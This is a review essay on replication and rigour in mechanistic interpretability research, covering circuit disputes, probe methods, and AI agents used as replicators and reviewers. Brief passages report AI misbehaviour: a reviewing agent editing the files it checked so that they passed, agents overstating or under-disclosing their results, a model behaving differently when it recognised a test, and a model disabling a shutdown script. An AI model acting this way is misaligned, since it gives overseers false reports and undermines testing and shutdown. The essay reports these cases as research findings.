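| Change | Expected if the network uses cosets | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two shuffles | Failure, because they store different cosets | 1% |
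| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's values | Failure, because matching values no longer cancel | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | No harm, because they still cancel | 100% |
| Let neurons output the size of their input, ignoring its sign | No harm, because each neuron now catches every mismatch | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. One would normally expect altering every neuron in a trained network to damage it, and GCR gives no reason to expect an improvement.

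Most of the earlier evidence fits the new account too. Stander and colleagues proved that, under conditions they observed in their networks, counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives scores that correlate with the GCR formula. The earlier ablations had removed parts that are essential under both accounts. Stander's team found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number indicating whether a shuffle is odd or even. Rerunning the original code would therefore have reproduced the numbers without showing that a second explanation also fitted them.

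### Checking explanations with proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; a different group from the developers of distributed alignment search) found a structure that both teams had missed. The neurons' weights follow the matrices, as in GCR, but only through the matrices' effect on a small set of points. With four cards, these points are like the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting the tetrahedron so that its corners land on one another. A matrix describes this movement, but a network that only tracks which corner lands where is using cosets. With five cards, the shape has five corners in four dimensions.

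They then tested their account by trying to prove how accurate the network is. The simplest proof runs all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. If an explanation is good, it should allow a shorter proof:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised version, using its symmetry to avoid checking every case separately.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits differ from the idealised ones.
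4. Count an answer as proved if the lead is too large for those differences to reverse.

If the right answer leads by 10 and no logit is off by more than 4, the real lead is at least 2. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false, because step 3 measures the real network.

For $S_5$, the proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their explanation is more complete, although supporters of the earlier ones might have found better ways to turn them into proofs. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be missing something, or the proof's bounds may be too loose. The method also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since two different ones could each lead to a short proof.

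Lan and colleagues, arguing for common standards, blame this dispute on inconsistent methods, but the two teams had used the same task and architecture. Better guidelines might have encouraged the first team to look for rival explanations, though neither team could have checked for a structure nobody had thought of.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, also try to unite the Clock and the Pizza. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. This predicts that the number of frequencies should grow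 with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ in detail, as two programs can carry out the same search in different ways. These differences still matter for predicting a network's mistakes, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

The choice of mathematical analysis can also make similar algorithms look different. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use many frequencies at once, so researchers thought their algorithm was different from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of an analysis designed for addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives $3^6 = 1$. When the study analysed the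 networks in terms of such exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the algorithm looked like the one for addition.

### Who replicates, and why

Most of these checks came from researchers with a new result to publish. Zhong, Stander and Wu each led a study that found something the earlier work had missed. A repeat that only confirms a finding is harder to publish, so confirmations probably go unreported more often than disagreements. Checking is also a lot of work, even in such a small network. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to understand why their interpretation differed. They thank Chughtai for discussions, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Junior researchers can't always count on such encouragement from a well-known figure whose paper they are criticising.

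A few groups check published results for their own sake or make checking easier. According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research and collect them in one place. ARBOR, a project of David Bau's laboratory, lets people post questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results. Companies sometimes invite replications, as Anthropic did for its workspace paper. People post many smaller checks only on forums and chat servers, where they get thanks and perhaps a reputation among specialists. That may be enough to motivate a check that takes an evening, but probably not one that takes a month.

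### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of replication, and published circuits seem a natural test of this. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuit-analysis tasks from earlier papers, including IOI. The agent received the list of components and had to work out what each one does. It proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts, and ran activation patching and other tests, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another model, GPT-5, compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

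The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go. Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Without running any experiments, Claude could name the heads in the IOI circuit and describe their roles from memory, though it listed five duplicate token heads where Wang and colleagues had found three. It never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

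The researchers mixed the results of the agent's experiments with scrambled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy on IOI fell sharply once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain its accuracy. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the scrambled results.

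Some of the expert explanations were also incomplete. An earlier paper had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, that head's strongest attention was on the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may still suit IOI prompts, but it is too simple as a general description. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

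Haklay and colleagues therefore suggest a score that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups of heads scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts clearly did better than chance, but their low scores suggest that heads with the same label are often far from interchangeable.

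### AI agents as reviewers

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, used agents to check research. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads the report, inspects the data and runs the code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a separate agent can reproduce them without seeing the report, and whether they hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had replicated a known study, ten in which an agent had explored an open question, and ten by human researchers.

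Human experts found 87 problems in these projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its verdicts matched the experts' on more than 80% of the checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't run the code. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took under 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for those by people.

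Some of the problems were serious. One agent reported that its results "strongly" supported an IOI circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. A human-written project lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper.

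More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. A missing software package or repetitive code could cause a failure. The system also ran three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run did. The human comparison is limited too, because the three experts also wrote the study and each project had only one reviewer. They rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but their ratings aren't an independent check of the 51 extra problems.

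Bai and colleagues expect people to remain better at judging what a result means. For example, only a human noticed that a figure presented as general came from a single translation task. MechEvalAgent's tests on new models were sometimes shallow. It may well have passed the GCR study, whose measurements supported the study's conclusion and held up on other groups. The system also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

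## How published claims were weakened or corrected

The dispute over how small networks combine shuffles ended with a better explanation of much the same measurements. Similarly, other researchers broadly confirmed the main measurements behind each of three better-known claims about language models, but found that they didn't support everything people had concluded from them.

### Where a model stores facts

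Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name (here "Space Needle") with random noise. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the clean residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

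They tested this by editing the MLPs with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, $W$, as a lookup table that turns a key $k$, which stands for the subject, into a value $v$, which holds what the model recalls about it. To insert a false fact, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

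Multiplying this by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys found in ordinary text and helps limit the effect on other subjects. After such edits, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it assigned the higher probability to the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

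Edits to the middle layers generalised best, and tracing had also found large effects there. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

Earlier work had compared tracing results with edit success using averages across facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME is normally applied to GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

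This test may slightly underrate tracing because ROME works so well. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It was most useful in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer even though noise had garbled the subject.

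A successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the fact before the edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers, which should have made them more cautious about using edits to confirm where a fact is stored.

Much of the original work still holds. ROME still changes facts, and Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals which activations carry a fact while the model runs. Tracing also correctly identified the last token of the subject's name, which is the best token to edit on average. Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions, but this doesn't show whether the two groups agreed.

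Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether these methods edit knowledge. Dai and colleagues had made the related proposal that each fact depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs. Niu and colleagues applied the same neuron search to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word but tends to appear with plural nouns. Editing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right word and the wrong one. For facts, an earlier evaluation had found that this kind of edit worked in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

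ROME was much more reliable, but its edits were narrow. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Meng and colleagues had already disclosed this problem, explaining that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues also repeated the causal tracing and found that the neat division between MLPs in the middle layers and attention in the late ones disappeared for grammar and for many individual facts.

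The grammar experiment is a useful baseline because, if the search finds equally tidy neurons for plural words, finding them for a fact is weak evidence that the network has a special store of facts. Facts may still depend on the MLPs, since Niu and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism handles both facts and grammar. Their stronger conclusion, that the MLPs hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge, depends partly on how much a model must be able to do with a fact to count as knowing it.

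### Finding what a model knows without labels

Researchers normally train a truth probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, which doesn't help with questions people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers every question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for each version. It subtracts the average activation for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

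$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one version is true. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to meet these conditions.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may just have disrupted the model's answers, rather than made it give wrong answers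 while still representing the right ones internally. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested the method on a model that was lying.

The paper also reported that a simpler method, which ignores consistency and uses the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most, scored 70.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the simpler method achieved about 95% of CCS's improvement over guessing. Emmons pointed out in May 2023 how little the consistency conditions seemed to add. Huben had already suggested that a model able to play many roles might have many truth-like features, and Roger had built several different probes that all met the conditions well. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had also criticised Azaria and Mitchell's lie-detecting probes, found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't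 guarantee that a probe finds truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned this into a short proof. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let the probe answer $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The quantity that CCS minimises is then

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

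A probe can get the best possible score without measuring whether anything is true. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute a particular property, and training may not find a probe that does.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice. They gave DeepMind's Chinchilla model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes distinguished the two words perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly classified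 the topic correctly.

Ordinary prompts don't end in a random "Banana", so these experiments don't show how often CCS goes wrong in normal use. They do refute the argument that consistency singles out knowledge. The Alice experiments are more worrying, because representing what different people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had addressed this kind of objection in a post from the month the CCS paper appeared, suggesting that there would be few truth-like features, so researchers could find the right one by checking them all. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, but they base this on what would help a model predict text rather than on a count.

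The accuracy figures held up, and so did the idea of comparing two versions of a question. Probes trained with labels kept working throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the information was still in the activations, but CCS could not reliably pick it out. Burns discussed the work with Farquhar and colleagues or commented on drafts before it was published. Other researchers later tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature will be knowledge.

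### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text. Induction heads copy whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

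They followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early on, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models normally can't form these heads and showed little improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could do the same job, the improvement appeared there too. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

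| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also named the most likely alternative, which is that other heads that work together across layers might form at the same time and matter more in large models.

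Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival of roughly this kind. Other researchers had already discovered function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this output to a prompt with useless examples can make the model do the task anyway. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt (ten in this study).

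Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to support the older account. But function vector heads also tended to score high on the test for induction, at around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment and left the strongest 2% of function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

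On Olsson and colleagues' own measure, however, induction heads had a larger effect than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered much more than random heads. This last result fits poorly with the strong grades Olsson and colleagues gave their evidence from small models, but the two studies used different models and test procedures.

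Yin and Steinhardt's experiment shows that heads specialising in induction are largely unnecessary for few-shot learning in the larger models. The heads they left in place could still do some induction, so the experiment doesn't show that induction is irrelevant. They also found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads early in training, while none changed the other way. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

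Induction heads still seem essential for simpler patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

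Olsson and colleagues distinguished their measure from few-shot learning and called their evidence preliminary. Yin and Steinhardt unfairly describe the earlier study as one of small models without MLPs, though it included models with up to 13 billion parameters. Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to the original paper, gave feedback on Yin and Steinhardt's.

### How corrections reach readers

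Researchers should stop using a false claim, but they can keep using a sound finding once they know its limits. The table classifies the four corrections and measures time from each original paper's first appearance.

| Claim | Corrected by | Time | What was wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edits confirm where tracing locates facts | Hase and colleagues, at Google and the University of North Carolina | 11 months | False for individual facts | A causal test on each fact instead of averages |
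| MLPs store factual knowledge | Niu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto | 27 months | Too broad | A baseline, such as grammar, and wider data, such as reversed facts |
| Consistency singles out what a model knows | Levinstein and Herrmann, then Farquhar and colleagues at Google | 7 and 12 months | False | Taking the simpler baseline in the original paper more seriously |
| Induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models | Yin and Steinhardt, at Berkeley | 35 months | Too broad, especially for few-shot learning | A causal test on larger models, or a claim limited to the original measure |

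The original papers are all famous, so these times probably make the field look quicker to correct claims than it is. The last correction may have taken longest because it compared induction heads with function vector heads, a rival explanation that someone had to discover first. All four corrections came from other teams, although Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the CCS paper and the correction to the claim about induction heads.

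Most of the measurements in these papers were sound, so retracting them would have been the wrong response. Journals and conferences retract papers when readers can't rely on the results. These papers needed a note about what their results don't show. A correction published as a separate paper leaves the original unchanged, so readers can easily miss it.

Some later papers show signs of this. A year after Hase and colleagues' study, *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) used tracing results to choose which layer to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) did the same in a model with two layers. The choice probably did little harm, since ROME works at most layers, but tracing was a poor reason for it. A survey, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), describes induction heads as "believed to be critical" for in-context learning and cites Olsson and colleagues,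 but doesn't mention that they graded their evidence by model size.

Authors can partly fix this by adding a dated note to the online version of a paper, with a link to the study that narrowed its claim. Anthropic did something similar when it put a notice above its old advice on training autoencoders. People who cite a graded claim can also include the grade, such as "strong evidence in small models, correlational in large ones" for induction heads.

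## How much rigour a young field can afford

Stricter checks before publication might have caught some of the mistakes that took seven months to nearly three years to correct, but they would also have held back papers whose measurements were mostly sound. People often defend looser standards by arguing that mechanistic interpretability is too young for strict ones.

### Kuhn's preparadigmatic fields

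This defence draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, a field is preparadigmatic until it matures and its scientists share a paradigm, which leads them to agree on which problems matter, which methods to use and what counts as a solution. In *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced Distill's series on circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought the description of a preparadigmatic field fitted interpretability uncomfortably well. For example, some researchers wanted to judge methods by benchmarks and others by studies with human users.

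Olah and colleagues brought Kuhn into the debate, but they didn't argue for low standards of evidence. They proposed to treat a network more like an organism, and to make claims about it that an experiment could contradict. Small circuits suit this approach because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Their essay gave seven arguments that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. For example, they rotated images and saw one neuron stop firing as the neuron for the next angle became active. They also built replacement neurons by setting the weights by hand, and the replacements behaved much like the originals.

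"Zoom In" defended bold claims with the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues offered three speculative claims of their own in the same spirit, and admitted that their evidence for the third, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, was only anecdotal. Schwann is a favourable example, though, because he is remembered for the two claims he got right, while biologists whose claims were all wrong are mostly forgotten.

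Calling mechanistic interpretability preparadigmatic, in Kuhn's sense, helps explain why its researchers disagree about evidence, but it doesn't justify accepting weak evidence or settle how much is enough. As *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* points out, Kuhn thought research without a paradigm amounted to collecting facts more or less at random. Not everyone agrees that the field is preparadigmatic. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that the wider field of interpretability already has two paradigms, building models that are explainable by design and explaining finished models afterwards, and that neither has been fruitful.

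### The defence of qualitative work

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that rigour looks different in a young field. They warn against reducing rich data to a single number too early, because very different datasets can have the same average, spread and correlation, and only a plot reveals the difference. They had made this mistake themselves with tanh regularisation, a new way of training sparse autoencoders. The summary numbers looked promising until the team inspected the features and found that the numbers were misleading.

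They especially criticise papers that define a metric, claim that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. The error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property. Automated scores for autoencoder features had this problem, since random networks could also score well.

They also argue that a young field may not have thought of the right theory yet, whereas scientists in a mature field can often design an experiment to choose between two known theories. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so even careful testing of the listed options would not have found the right one. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* gives a similar example of a sensor that responds both to heat and to two gases mixing. Someone who had never heard of entropy would probably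 conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

Olah and Jermyn suggest trusting a qualitative result when it shows a "signal of structure", meaning a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope, which would be convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and not mentioned them. Saliency maps don't meet this standard, because much of their structure comes from the input image.

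This criterion is sensible but hard to apply by eye. Researchers ran a comparison, counted the results and found that the sentences that most strongly activated random directions in BERT looked as coherent as those for real neurons, because text has plenty of structure of its own. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", and they want qualitative and quantitative work to support each other.

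### The case for speed

If researchers don't yet know the right question, they usually learn more from ten rough experiments than from one polished one. Many of these experiments take little time. Nanda needed about 20 hours to find the "mine or theirs" representation in Othello-GPT, and a formal study could then test it. Sharing rough results early also lets someone with a better idea or more computing power take over. Polishing also takes work from other people, and it exhausted Distill's volunteer editors.

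Standards can also do harm if a field sets them before it understands its measurements. In 2022, a rule requiring researchers to publish the most faithful circuit would have favoured the cruder of the two circuits for identifying indirect objects. A year later, a rule requiring high automated scores for autoencoder features would have rewarded features that respond to a single word. Once reviewers expect a score, people design methods to raise it, and the score becomes hard to abandon.

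However, this is a reason not to make particular scores compulsory, and a much weaker reason against requiring held-out prompts, random baselines or a count of failed attempts, because these checks don't depend on any theory of what features or circuits are. Most of them also take fairly little time or compute.

### A field without a scoreboard

In 2025 the researcher Zach Furman argued that interpretability researchers had picked up habits from the rest of machine learning that only work there. People who try to make AI systems more capable can work loosely because they can quickly weed out bad ideas using public benchmarks. If a new training trick doesn't raise the score, they drop it, however convincing the explanation for it was. Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, similarly says modern AI advanced through trial and error aimed at better performance, without the scientific foundations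 of a mature discipline.

Interpretability has no measure of whether someone has understood a network, so a wrong explanation can go uncorrected for years. Furman thought that saliency maps, studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders had all attracted excitement and then stalled when follow-up work undermined them. He worried that such episodes harm the field because researchers spend time refuting false findings instead of building on true ones.

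His main example comes from neuroscience. Researchers applied standard methods for studying brains to the 6502, an early microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. They removed parts to see what failed, and measured what individual parts responded to. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information. Furman wanted researchers to ask, before publishing, how they might be fooling themselves and which test would show it, though he didn't propose a particular standard.

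One of the developers of InterpBench, a set of test models with known mechanisms, replied that such models could provide the missing way to score methods, because researchers can check whether a method finds the known mechanism. Furman agreed that this was valuable but thought it could never be as dependable as a capabilities benchmark. Developers can't be sure that a realistically trained model learned the mechanism they expected, and a model forced to learn a chosen mechanism may be unlike those that people want to understand. A method could therefore score well on the test models and still fail on ordinary ones.

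His answer is convincing, and the auditing games described earlier support it. Interpretability tools found planted secrets, but they didn't help agents predict the causes of a model's natural behaviour. Furman's history is a bit harsh, as he admitted about autoencoders. Standards may already be rising. *High-level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a reputed sceptic, describes much early work as "just-so stories" but reports a definite improvement since.

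### Two sources of feedback

If a field has no ready-made measure of progress, researchers have to build one. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and still hopes to understand networks completely, calls for stricter metrics. He would test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict the feature's activations, replacing the real activations with the predictions, and checking that the model still works as well. For circuits, he suggests causal scrubbing or a better method.

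According to Gao, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics that researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. This creates an incentive problem, because someone who adopts a stricter metric may do much better work yet get a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao proposes that the field give much more credit for rigour.

Gao doesn't say which metrics give zero, but a test that everything fails can't show which of two methods is better. The most useful metric is therefore the strictest one on which some methods still do better than others. His team took a step in this direction by training models with very few connections. Their circuits have about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, while Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team also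 replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general text, which is a harder test than using averages over prompts for the same task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao's team built new models to be easy to understand, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

A commenter objected that full understanding is out of reach however researchers measure it, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter still wanted some researchers to pursue Gao's approach, partly because it may carry over better to future AI systems.

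Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose practical tasks instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the same month, describes how the team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders, which it judged by how well they reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what the improvement meant. They learned more from proxy tasks, which stand in for goals they can't test yet. For example, they expected a probe built from autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

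Google DeepMind's favourite example is from Anthropic, whose tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the rise could instead have occurred because the subtracted direction was itself linked to misbehaviour, but doubts it.

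The team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. The test can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, but it shouldn't be stated only in the field's own terms. Showing that a direction makes a model more likely to attempt blackmail is better evidence than showing that an autoencoder feature is "causally meaningful".

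Such tests can take little effort. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described a model that sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish some maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the colleague added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, the model stopped disabling the script.

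People can become good at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, describes this as the main risk of the approach. Potts also favours methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, but concedes that this preference could narrow the field.

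Others think the two-week limit would prevent breakthroughs. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The post itself describes a successful team that works more freely, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, the group spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding anything it could test. Nanda's team thinks this approach works partly because the group can study new models before almost anyone else, so there is a lot for it to find.

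Another commenter supported proxy tasks by quoting Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms win acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers consider urgent. If so, a young field matures partly by passing tests that are accepted beyond any one school of thought.

### What a proof costs

The strictest available standard is mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next lower number, then copies what it attends to.

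The researchers turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later did for networks that combine permutations. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the model, the calculation has to allow for the most damage that part could do, which makes this a much stricter test than ordinary ablation.

| Proof | What it does | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
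|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs all 16.8 million possible inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and proves that the rest follow | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Also groups small numbers together and treats parts of the model separately | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic with a cruder limit on errors | Simplifies one path through the model further | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

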